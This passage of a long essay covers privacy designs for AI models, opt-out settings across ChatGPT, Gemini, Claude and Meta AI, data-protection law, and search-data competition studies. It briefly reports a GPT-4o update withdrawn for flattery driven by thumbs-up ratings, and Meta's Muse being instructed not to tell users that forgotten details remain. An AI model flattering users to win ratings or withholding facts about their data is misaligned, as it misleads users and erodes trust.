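Masking lowered accuracy by 20 points or more with either cloud system. PAAC did no better than the standard tool on these tasks, but it leaked much less. It did better on the shopping tasks, where it completed 89.8% without masking and 58.5% under the strictest rules. PAAC's accuracy fell by 21 points on the airline tasks and 31 on the shopping tasks as the rules became stricter, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as stable. They ran the small model on a data-centre chip, so a phone would take longer.

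Zhou and colleagues found that most details could be removed without harm, but here masking caused large losses, probably because the requests differ. Someone asking for help with a letter may mention a name and a town that don't affect the advice. An airline agent can't do anything without the date and the booking reference, and the software can make a mistake each time it masks or restores one.

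Even with masking, PAAC deliberately leaves the type of each detail visible, so the cloud model can still tell that someone is working out what is left after rent. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes an attempt to let the local model consult the cloud without revealing what the user is trying to do. Other designs leak in less obvious ways. In one, a small model with access to the private text and a large cloud model write the answer together, word by word, and the device uploads only the small model's probabilities for the next word. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) found that those probabilities can be enough to reconstruct parts of the private text. Choosing more carefully what to upload at each step reduced the leak without making the answers worse.

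### Planning a trip under each design

Suppose a user asks, "Plan three days in Lisbon after my conference, with a hotel near my sister's flat." The assistant needs the conference's end date from the user's calendar and the sister's address from an old message. It also needs flights, hotel prices and a map, which are public.

| | Ordinary cloud assistant | Model on the device | Sealed server | Local model that masks details |
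|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the assistant's maker | The request, the calendar entry and the message with the address | Nothing | The same as for the ordinary assistant, but encrypted | The request, with placeholders for the date and the address |
| Who can read it there | The company | Nobody | Only the protected software, if the design works | The company |
| What may remain afterwards | Chats, notes and, depending on settings, training data | Nothing | Nothing | The edited request |
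| What goes to travel sites | City, dates and area, then name and payment details to book | The same | The same | The same |
| Likely quality of the plan | That of the best models | Much weaker | That of whichever model the company runs there | Good if the city stays visible, poor if not |

The travel sites receive the same information under every design, because a hotel needs a guest's name and dates and a map service needs the area to search. Keeping the assistant on the phone protects the calendar and the sister's message, but not these trip details.

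Masking works well for the address, because the remote model can write a search for hotels within a kilometre of ADDRESS and the phone can run it with the real street. But if the trip is to Lisbon, masking the city prevents the remote model from using what it learned in training about Lisbon's hills, museums or trams. Yuan and colleagues name travel planning as a weak point of PAAC for this reason, unless the device has its own tools for searching the web, maps and flights. Most people would probably let the model see the city, but software has to make that decision for each detail, and models tend to make it badly.

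On current evidence, the sealed server suits this request best, provided the user trusts the company's design. It can run a large model on the full details without keeping any of them. The phone is enough if the user only wants to know when the conference ends. If the user returns to the plan a week later, the assistant will need the draft, which can be kept on the phone or in the user's own storage.

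## What users lose when they opt out

People who don't want an assistant's maker to hold or use their data can stop the company from training models on their chats, turn off memory, turn off chat history, or disconnect their mail and files. These choices are easy to confuse because the switches are close together in the settings. Refusing training usually doesn't change how the assistant works, but disconnecting mail ends the tasks that depend most on personal data.

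### What each choice switches off

The table shows how opting out affects personal accounts, based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and the companies' other help pages.

| Choice | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse training | Chats, memory and apps keep working | No separate switch for typed chats, so users have to turn off the log | Chats, memory and apps keep working | The chatbot keeps working, but the refusal may not cover chats |
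| Switch off memory | Answers stop using past chats, which stay in the history | Answers stop using past chats, which stay in the log | Pausing leaves the notes unused, and resetting deletes them | Users can delete remembered details, but the help pages describe no general switch |
| Switch off the log | No general switch, but temporary chats stay out of the history | Google deletes new chats after 72 hours and doesn't train on them, but Gmail, Maps and many other apps stop working in Gemini | No general switch, but incognito chats stay out of the history | No general switch, but Incognito Chat saves nothing, according to Meta |
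| Disconnect mail or files | Future access ends, but old chats that used the content stay | Future access ends, but content already in the log stays | Future access ends, but text already copied into chats stays | Meta AI still uses Facebook and Instagram activity |

Opting out of training has exceptions. If a ChatGPT user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Voice recordings and Codex, the company's coding agent, have their own settings. Anthropic may still use Claude conversations that it has flagged for safety review. Google still turns Gemini chats into anonymised data to improve its services, whatever the user's settings.

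The sources conflict on whether Europeans can object to Meta's use of their conversations with Meta AI. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), they can object to the use of their public posts but not of these conversations. However, a copy of Meta's objection form covers both.

Switching off memory also does less than many people might expect. If a ChatGPT user turns it back on, ChatGPT can build new memories from any chats still in the history, including those from when memory was off. But Claude leaves out conversations held while memory was paused.

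According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can let a temporary chat draw on their existing memories without creating new ones. However, MacRumors (2026) notes that OpenAI may store these chats for 30 days and that Google keeps Gemini's for up to three days. Meta says it can't access the environment where it processes incognito chats, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the mechanism for outsiders to verify this has faced scrutiny.

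### Missing data and bundled features

When a feature stops working because a user declines to share data, the cause may be technical or commercial. One way to tell is to ask whether the feature could still work with the data the user does allow. If it could, the company has imposed the loss by requiring data the feature doesn't need; otherwise, the loss follows from the missing data.

An assistant with no record of last week's chat can't continue planning the trip discussed in it, whatever the company's policy. OpenAI says Your Year with ChatGPT, an annual review of a person's conversations, requires both the saved memories and chat history settings to be on. In Claude's older version of memory, which some business customers still have, pausing memory hides a monthly recap. In both cases the chats still exist, but the company can't summarise them without using them.

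Gemini has the clearest example of an imposed penalty. Its activity log, called Keep activity, is on by default for adults. When a user turns it off, Gemini can no longer use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps, Flights, Hotels, YouTube or Spotify, according to a July 2026 Google help page. Searching for flights requires a route and a date, and Google describes the flight information Gemini uses as publicly available. Reading an email requires access to the mailbox, which Google already holds.

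Google's exceptions make a technical explanation harder to believe. With the log off, Gemini on an Android phone can still use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, which involve contacts and call records. It can also refer to the past 24 hours of a conversation, which is enough for most questions about an email.

Turning off the log also stops Gemini's Tasks feature from operating a web browser in the cloud for the user. A task that runs for weeks needs to keep some data, but Google stores the browser's cookies and files separately from the log, and turning the log off doesn't delete them.

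Someone who only wants to stop Google from training on their chats also can no longer use Gemini for tasks that require personal data, such as finding a hotel confirmation number. Instead of opting out, they can use a temporary chat for sensitive questions, but they have to remember to open one each time.

OpenAI once tied chat history to training in a similar way. In April 2023, Roth reported in *OpenAI will let you turn off your chat history in ChatGPT* that users who wanted to keep their conversations out of training had to turn off their chat history. They can now opt out of training and keep their history, so the earlier restriction was never technically necessary.

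Some ChatGPT users may still have to give up saved memories to stop the assistant from drawing on their past chats. In *Restore "Reference Chat History" Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains of no longer being able to turn off the use of past chats and keep a list of saved memories, even though the list doesn't need those chats. OpenAI's support staff replied that the option still existed, but the company's help page mentions it only for accounts whose settings include it, so it is unclear how many people have lost it.

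Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see (Meta, 2025). In regions where this policy applies, people who object to the advertising have to give up the whole assistant (Fortune, 2025), although it doesn't need to choose ads to answer questions.

Meta gives people more choice in Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that users can disconnect any service, opt out of training and keep their conversations away from its ad systems. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use people's requests unless they turn that off.

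### Why refusing training costs one person almost nothing

Everyone who uses a given version of ChatGPT or Claude uses the same trained model, so someone who opts out of having their chats used for training still gets all the improvements that come from other people's chats. Their own chats would have made no noticeable difference to the model.

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans or from developers who pay to use its models through its programming interface. These customers pay for the service and would hardly accept worse answers because of a default setting.

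A rough calculation suggests that one person's opting out has almost no effect on a model's errors. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to *N*^−0.1, where *N* is the amount of training text. Suppose the errors that users' chats can help correct fall at the same rate as more people contribute. With 100 million contributors, one refusal raises those errors by about one part in a billion. If half refuse, the errors rise by 7%, and if nine in ten refuse, by 26%.

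The formula is only an illustration, because chats are more useful for some purposes than others, and companies have other sources of data. Meta also trains on public, licensed and synthetic data, and says it uses people's interactions to keep improving its AI features. A company could also pay people for the data it needs. In PRISM-X, ratings from 1,500 paid volunteers produced most of the gain from tuning a small model. More than a billion people use Meta AI each month, so if 99% of them refused, more than ten million would still contribute.

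Widespread opt-outs could do more damage if some groups opted out more than others. If people who discuss an illness, or who speak a less common language, opted out more often, the model would have fewer examples of their requests. It might then get worse for everyone in those groups, including people who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

An individual therefore loses little by opting out. In its publication *Claude*, the campaign group Privacy International recommends opting out because models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. Opting out works best early, because neither Meta nor Anthropic can remove a person's data from a model that has already been trained on it.

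### Supplying the context by hand

People who switch off memory have to type in any context that matters. The monthly cost is

minutes = sessions × share of sessions that need past context × minutes of typing

In the four-month diary study, people referred to an earlier conversation in about 3.5% of sessions. At that rate, someone with 40 sessions a month would do so 1.4 times. If they had to type 60 words of missing context each time, at 40 words a minute, each explanation would take a minute and a half, or about two minutes a month in total.

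That share probably understates the need, and a diary requires less continuity than most work. Someone who needs past context in half of their sessions would have to explain it 20 times a month. That takes 30 minutes a month, or six hours a year, so memory clearly saves them time.

A one-page profile would recover some of what users lose by opting out. The user can write it once and paste it into chats, or save it in ChatGPT's custom instructions or Gemini's equivalent. In the table, the profile takes five minutes a month to update, and the user types whatever it doesn't cover.

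| Sessions that need past context | Typing everything | Profile covers 80% of needs | Profile covers 25% of needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 of 40 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 of 40 | 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 28 minutes |

The light user spends more time maintaining the profile than it saves, though it could still be worth having for facts the user might forget to mention. For the heavy user, the result depends on the kind of context. A page can hold slow-changing facts such as a job, a diet, a family and a preferred style of answer, but not the current state of five unfinished projects.

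For projects, the user can ask the assistant for a short summary at the end of each session, save it in a file and paste it in next time. If that takes 20 seconds per session, it adds up to five minutes instead of 22 over the 15 sessions that the weaker profile doesn't cover.

In trials with real users, people rated a short profile or summary about as highly as a record of earlier conversations, which is some evidence on quality. Those trials didn't involve long projects, so the 80% figure is more plausible for everyday questions than for work. How the assistant uses the profile also matters, since PRISM-X participants preferred a small model without a profile.

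### What the law requires

Some laws distinguish between losses caused by missing data and losses a company imposes on people who opt out. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from combining a person's data across services without consent. According to the act's recitals, the explanatory text before the rules, people who refuse should get a less personalised but equivalent service, which may be worse only as a direct result of the missing data. The binding articles also prohibit gatekeepers from degrading a service for people who use their rights under the act.

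Under that test, Google could lawfully stop Gemini from remembering last week's chat, but would find it hard to justify removing flight search. The duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, though it can designate virtual assistants. In April 2025, the Commission enforced the consent rule by fining Meta €200 million for making Europeans choose between personalised ads and a paid subscription, without offering an equivalent service that used less of their data.

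The EU's Digital Services Act has a narrower rule, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The act doesn't require that version to be good, so a shop could comply with a list of bestsellers like the one that cut Alibaba's home page sales by 81%. The rule covers recommendations on designated services, so it would apply to a chat assistant only if the Commission treated the assistant, or its web search, as one of them.

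China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let people switch off personalised recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics. When someone switches them off, the company must stop at once. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also bars companies from refusing service to people who don't consent to the use of their data, unless the service needs it. These rules protect access to the service, but they don't guarantee that it will be as good without personalisation.

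California's privacy law generally bars businesses from charging people more or giving them worse service for using their privacy rights. But businesses can offer a different price or quality if the difference reasonably reflects the value of the person's data. For an assistant, that requires estimating what the data is worth, and companies have published very little that would help anyone do so.

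### How many people refuse, and what happens to them

No assistant company appears to have published how many users turn off training, memory or logging. The closest evidence comes from advertising. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied an American industry programme that lets people refuse ads based on their browsing. Only 0.23% of the ads shown in the United States went to people who had opted out, and these people tended to be more technically sophisticated. If the same is true of assistants, the users who opt out are probably also the best able to supply context by hand.

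How many people refuse depends heavily on how a company asks. Those Americans had to find a website and change a setting. In 2021, Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and the analytics firm Flurry estimated that fewer than one in five users agreed in the first weeks. Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, and so is Gemini's log, so a low opt-out rate would be weak evidence that users are happy with these defaults.

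The Johnson study found that ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less, and that the websites and the ad exchange bore the loss. It did not measure what users lost. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. People who choose such a feed may react differently from study volunteers, and spending less time on an app isn't necessarily a loss.

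### What users know about the data

People can't weigh an opt-out properly if they don't know what the assistant has stored about them. Dash and colleagues studied records donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of these users, 65 had at least one saved memory, but only 25 had ever asked ChatGPT to save one.

The finding that users had asked for only 4% of the 2,050 memories comes from a search for words such as "remember" and "note that". The researchers' examples are in English, and many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France and Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports a similar result and contrasts it with OpenAI's statement, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." But OpenAI also stated in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

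The researchers counted who started each memory but did not ask people whether they were aware of it, so neither result shows what the users knew. The contents suggest that some would be surprised. Of the participants with saved memories, 54% had at least one in the categories that European law specially protects, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to store such information unless the user asked. About half of the memories recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure over career decisions.

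Claude now gives users a separate choice about storing sensitive information. By default, it doesn't save details about health, religion, politics and similar subjects. The first time it leaves out such a detail, it shows a notice with the option to turn saving on. Anthropic excludes some information whatever the user chooses, including immigration status and criminal history. A user can therefore keep the most sensitive details from being stored and still let Claude remember a work deadline.

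Users can inspect their saved memories, but the list may be incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary can omit details, and the *FORGETMENOT* tests confirmed this. Loomba and Leong point out that European and Californian laws let people correct information about themselves, and that Californian law also counts a company's inferences as personal information. Omissions weaken these rights because people can't ask a company to correct an inference they have never seen.

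TIME read the internal instructions of Meta's AI agent, Muse, for its article *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). Every hour, Muse updates its notes on users and the people they mention. Users can open these notes, though it is unclear how many know that. They can also tell Muse to forget something, but the message that mentioned it may remain in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to tell them this.

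## Google and Bing: data pooled from many users

One person who opts out of training barely affects a model built on everyone's chats, but a company with data from a billion people might still have an advantage over one with data from a million. Web search is the best-studied case, because Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and economists have measured how much its data helps.

Search engines such as Google and Bing pool the queries and clicks of many people. If most people who type "jaguar speed" open the same page, a search engine can move that page up for the next person without knowing anything about that person. Google can also personalise results, but a study of German searches found that it often tailored them to the region and rarely to the individual.

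Google has argued that extra data soon stops helping and that the company leads because its search engine is better. Its critics describe a loop in which more users bring more data, the data improves the results, and better results attract more users.

### Cliqz with less and less data

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of data alone with the help of Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz collected anonymous records of what users of its browser software searched for on any search engine and what they clicked. In April 2020, it answered the same queries with 12 different amounts of this data, from all of it down to 0.1%, while keeping the algorithm and the index of web pages the same.

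To reduce the data, Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen share and rounded down. A page with ten clicks for a query kept five at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%.

The researchers sorted a week of German queries by popularity and sampled 1,000 from each of five groups.

| Queries | Average searches in the week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
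| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

For 493 of these queries, 563 online workers and two research assistants rated the top five results on a seven-point scale. They didn't know which search engine had produced the results or how much data it had used.

In the three more popular groups, ratings rose until Cliqz had about 20% of its data and then levelled off. In the two rarest groups, ratings were much lower and were still rising when Cliqz had all its data. The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's followed the same pattern. For the most popular queries, it levelled off at about 65%. People still rated the two engines about equally, since many queries have more than one good set of answers.

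The raters also judged results from Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For popular queries, all three engines did about equally well. For rare queries, meaning the last two groups, Google's ratings dropped slightly and Cliqz's dropped a lot. Rare queries made up 74% of searches, so they account for nearly all of Google's overall lead.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because an algorithm trained on less data would also work less well. But rounding click counts down makes the estimates less conservative. When the simulation keeps 90% of the data, a page with a single click loses it, whereas actually losing a tenth of the data would leave nine in ten such clicks. Single clicks are probably most common for rare queries, so the curve for those queries may look steeper than it should.

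The experiment also used only the data Cliqz had, so it doesn't show whether Google's data would have closed the gap. Cliqz used its own index of the web, which may have lacked some of the pages people wanted. Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient. They also cite a trial in China in which clicks on a smaller search engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6% when it lost access to the market leader's data.

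### Paying people to try Bing

Better results help a rival search engine only if people notice them and switch. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the searches that 1,461 Americans made on their computers over two months in 2024. At the start, 96% of them used Google.

The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The control group only learned how to change their bookmarks. The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and received help setting it. The paid trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they made the same active choice. The changed default group could earn $10 by switching their default to Bing for two days, and then heard nothing more about it.

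| Group | Bing's share of searches while payments lasted | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% |
| Paid trial, then active choice | 60% | 22% |
| Changed default | 73% | 40% |

Almost nobody left Google just because they had to choose a search engine. But many people had only a weak preference for it, since a $1 payment brought Bing's share to 31% over the two weeks. A $25 payment brought it to only 74%, so some people strongly preferred Google.

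People who took the money and met its conditions were then free to choose their search engine, and at the end of the study they still made more than a third of their searches on Bing. In a survey of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

Even more users stayed with Bing in the changed default group, partly through inattention. When the researchers asked them why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default. The effort of changing the setting hardly matters to people who are paying attention.

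Google's position as the default therefore keeps people who can't be bothered to change, and also keeps them from finding out that they might like another search engine. This may not be true on phones, which the experiment didn't cover. The participants also take paid surveys, so they may respond to small payments more than most people do.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they were paying to use it, with a browser extension that reversed the order of the links on every results page. This cut the rate at which people clicked the top link from about 24% to 8%, and they rated Bing's results lower. Yet their later use of Bing fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though a fall of up to 9 points would fit the data.

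### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate the value of more data. They took 43,991 queries with no record in the previous year and followed each for the next year. They measured quality by how often people clicked the top result, a standard industry measure.

Comparing each query with itself avoids confusing easy queries with popular ones, but clicks also change for other reasons. When a story breaks, people click through to read about it, while those who search a week later may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could attribute to a change in the top result. This assumes that data helps only by changing which results appear and in what order. They fitted the curve

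click rate = 0.181 + 0.0056 × (*n*^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

where *n* is the number of earlier searches for the query. Each tenfold increase in *n* adds roughly the same amount, between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points in the range up to 1,000 searches. The first nine extra searches therefore help about as much as the next ninety.

With access to Google's data, Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the experiment, a 15-point drop in click rate reduced Bing's market share by about 3.4 points among people who were trying it. At that ratio, a 1.3-point gain would add about 0.3 points of share, or 0.8 if the true effect is as large as the data allow, but people who never open Bing wouldn't notice the improvement.

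Allcott and colleagues built these effects into a model of the American desktop market, with Google and Bing as the only search engines.

| Change | Google's share | Change in users' benefit per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome asks people to choose when they install it | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
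| Bing is the default for two weeks, then people choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone pays attention and knows how good both engines are | 75.7% | +$5.92 |

In this model, sharing data barely changes market shares, while having users try Bing for two weeks and then choose a search engine shifts nearly 15% of the market. The feedback loop between users and data that worries critics is weak. When Bing gains users for some other reason, the extra data increases that gain by only about 1%.

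The researchers call this part of their work speculative. They estimated the curve from new queries only and applied it to old ones, and they didn't model how Google might respond. Three of the five have worked for Microsoft's research arm, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Bing supplied the logs, so their possible biases don't all favor the same company.

### Why Cliqz would gain more than Bing

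Klein and colleagues found that data matters a great deal, while Allcott and colleagues found that sharing it would change little. Differences in how much data each search engine already had explain most of the disagreement. Bing has plenty, so adding Google's would improve it only slightly, whereas Cliqz had far less and therefore more to gain.

Suppose Google's users have entered a query 1,000 times and a small rival's users have entered it once. On the Bing curve, sharing Google's searches with the rival would raise the rival's click rate for that query from 18.1% to 22.8%, a gain more than three times the average for Bing.

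How rare a query is also depends on whose records we count. The 74% figure comes from one week of searches by a small group of users, and many of those queries must be common on Google. In a year of Bing's much larger logs, queries with fewer than 100 searches made up about 39% of the total. Shared data would help most with queries that are rare on a small engine but common on Google.

The studies also measured different things, with Klein and colleagues asking whether results got better and Allcott and colleagues asking whether people would switch. Both can be right if data improves a small engine's results but few people try that engine. Klein and colleagues seem to accept much of this, since they list Google's brand and its payments for default placement as further obstacles. They also note that Microsoft's addition of ChatGPT to Bing in 2023, a huge investment in quality, had not noticeably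 reduced Google's market share by September 2024.

They still disagree about whether sharing data is necessary. In the simulations, Bing gains 15 points without data sharing. But Bing is an established product of a large company, and the model contains no new entrants. A search engine like Cliqz, which closed shortly after the experiment, might need the shared data to become good enough that people keep using it after a trial.

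### The American remedy and its treatment of AI assistants

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly through contracts that made its search engine the default. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what Google must do for six years from February 2026.

Google has to give qualified competitors the user data behind two of its models, GLUE and RankEmbed, at marginal cost. It must do so at least twice, but not continuously. The data comes from users in the United States and includes rare queries. Google must also share a list of the web pages in its index, but not its algorithms. For five years, it must supply search results for some of its rivals' queries. This can cover up to 40% of a rival's American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to push rivals to build their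 own systems.

AI assistants count as competitors if answering questions on a wide range of topics is one of their main functions. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explains that he wanted to stop Google from extending its search dominance to AI. He names OpenAI, Microsoft, and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should easily requalify each year. These companies can use the data to serve people through a search engine or an AI product.

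The judgment doesn't require Google to share people's conversations with Gemini, and it requires nothing of OpenAI. It also doesn't require Google to answer "synthetic queries" from rivals. Depending on how the court interprets that term, this could make the judgment less useful to an assistant that turns one question into several searches of its own.

The evidence from Bing suggests that Mehta chose one of the weaker remedies and rejected stronger ones, such as compulsory choice screens and a complete ban on payments for default placement. He did limit default agreements to one year, which gives rivals a regular chance to bid for the position, and he barred Google from tying its other apps to the distribution of Gemini.

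Google appealed in January 2026. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) wrote for the company that people use Google because they want to, and that sharing data would risk Americans' privacy. According to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026), Google was willing to follow the rest of the order during the appeal but not to share its data or results, and it objected to giving data to AI companies such as OpenAI. In May, MLex (2026) reported that Mehta had declined for now to pause the data sharing because it was still months away. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival receives data, so that Google can ask for a pause again.

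The government has appealed too. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The European Union has gone further on data. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that the EU's order, from July 2026, covers AI chatbots that search the web as well as rival search engines. Rivals will get daily records for five years. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google failed to have most unique queries removed. Removing them would have deprived rivals of the data that helped Cliqz most. But unique queries are also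 the most likely to reveal who typed them, for instance if they contain a name and an illness, so usefulness and privacy conflict here.

Licensing in Europe is due to start in January 2027, but The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has asked a court to suspend the order. In Britain, regulators have proposed listing AI assistants on the screens where people choose a search engine. According to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), Google opposes the proposal, and DuckDuckGo fears that the method for allocating places would favour large AI apps.

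### What an assistant company can learn from its users' chats

An assistant that searches the web needs good results, so Google's search data could help it directly. The order of the results probably matters less to an assistant than to a person, since an assistant can read ten pages as easily as one.

For the rest of its work, an assistant relies on what its model learned in training. A search engine has no click data for a query it has never seen, but a language model can often answer a new question by drawing on related text. Its answers should therefore depend less on other users' records. Several kinds of feedback from chats could still improve a model for everyone.

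| Feedback from users | What the company learns | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers | Which answers people like | Paid raters, or another model acting as judge |
| The requests themselves | What people want help with | Requests written by hired experts or generated by a model |
| Corrections, rephrased questions and abandoned chats | Where the model goes wrong | Tests with known answers |
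| Whether an agent's task succeeded | Which actions work on real websites and software | Simulated websites, or code with automatic tests |

Ratings from paid workers have replaced users' ratings quite successfully. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors instead of relying on a large pool of users. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But most of the requests in the training data came from OpenAI's customers, so user data still helped by showing what people ask for. The pooled tuning in PRISM-X also relied on paid participants.

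More feedback from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up may reward a pleasant answer that is wrong. Search clicks have similar flaws, since people click on sensational headlines, but a click at least shows that someone chose one page over others.

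Anthropic is a rough comparison. Until the autumn of 2025, it didn't train on consumers' chats by default, though it could use conversations that people had chosen to rate. Its Claude models were among the best available, despite having far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT. This suggests that a large stock of consumer chats isn't essential, although Anthropic had plenty of money for substitutes. It later started asking users to let it train on their chats, which suggests that it expects some benefit, but the data costs so little to collect that even a small benefit would justify asking.

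A company could settle much of this by repeating the Cliqz experiment with an AI assistant. It would train the same model with 1%, 10% and all of its users' feedback, then have people rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them. No assistant company appears to have published such a test. If the results resembled those for search, the gains from more feedback would level off early for common requests, such as drafting an email, and continue for longer with less common languages or specialised trades.

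Users' data may be hardest to replace when developing AI agents. An assistant that books flights has to cope with websites that change their layout, reject a valid card or time out halfway through a payment. Developers can simulate some of these failures, but only the ones they think of. A company whose agents make thousands of bookings a day also has a record of the failures its developers didn't think of, and its rivals can't get that record by hiring raters.

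## Memory, switching between assistants and market concentration

A company whose agents make thousands of bookings learns both from all its customers together and about each one separately. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call these across-user and within-user learning. The two affect competition differently. Google Maps learns across users, because data from every driver improves the traffic forecast for all of them, while Google's Nest thermostat learns within users by picking up one household's preferred temperatures.

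Across-user learning, such as learning from pooled search data, favours the largest firm. Within-user learning, which draws on a person's own history, does not help new users, however large the firm is. It ties each person to the firm that has their record, so an assistant with a million users could be as hard for each of them to leave as one with a billion.

### How large a lead a rival needs

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a customer chooses between an established firm and a rival in every period. The value of each product is its basic quality plus whatever the firm has learned. The rival wins the customer if its lead in basic quality is at least

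Δ = (1 − *δ*) × (gap now + *δ* × gap next month + *δ*² × gap the month after + …)

The gap in a given month is how much more the established firm's learning would be worth than the rival's if the customer went to the rival now. *δ* is the weight the customer gives to next month compared with this one. Δ is therefore an average of the gap over time, weighted toward the early months.

Memory saves the heavy user from the earlier estimate of typing time 30 minutes a month. If a new assistant saved that user nothing in the first month, 18 minutes in the second, 27 in the third and the full 30 from then on, switching would lose the user 30, 12 and 3 minutes in the first three months. With *δ* at 0.9, the rival would need to be better by only 4.3 minutes a month to make up for this. If it learned more slowly, with its savings rising from zero by three minutes a month, it would need a lead of 12.4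 minutes. A customer who thought only about the first month would want a 30-minute lead in either case.

How strongly memory discourages switching thus depends on how quickly a new assistant catches up. Most tests of user history found that a few items bring much of the gain, which suggests that the barrier to switching is low for patient people, though those who judge a new assistant by its first week see it at its worst.

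Hagiu and Wright show that price doesn't change the required lead under within-user learning, so it stays the same if both products are free, as the basic versions of most assistants are. They find that, for the same learning curves, the winning firm earns more from across-user learning than from within-user learning, because customers who foresee that their history will tie them to a firm want better terms before they commit. This difference disappears if customers are short-sighted.

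Learning from all users and learning about each individual can reinforce each other, even when the assistants are free. Memory makes it harder to switch assistants, so people want to settle on the one that most others will choose, since it will improve fastest. Hagiu and Wright model this for two firms that start with no data and have the same learning curves. If people expect everyone else to pick the better-known firm, the other needs a lead of *δ* times the smaller of two values: what learning from everybody is worth, and the average over time of what learning about the individual is worth. If these are 20 points and 3 points, and *δ* is 0.9, the lead needed is 2.7 points. If memory were worth nothing, it would be zero. This barrier therefore stays low when the benefit from memory is modest, however valuable the pooled data.

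*Contested Ground* (2025), a study of competition in generative AI from the consultancy Charles River Associates, cites Hagiu and Wright for the claim that data feedback can protect incumbents even from better products. Their model allows for that, but Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) describes how the advantage faded in speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets removed most of the value of a company's own customer data.

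### A rule for when a user moves

For one person deciding whether to change assistants, the theory reduces to a simple rule. They should move if

*Q* > (1 − *t*) × *M* + *E*

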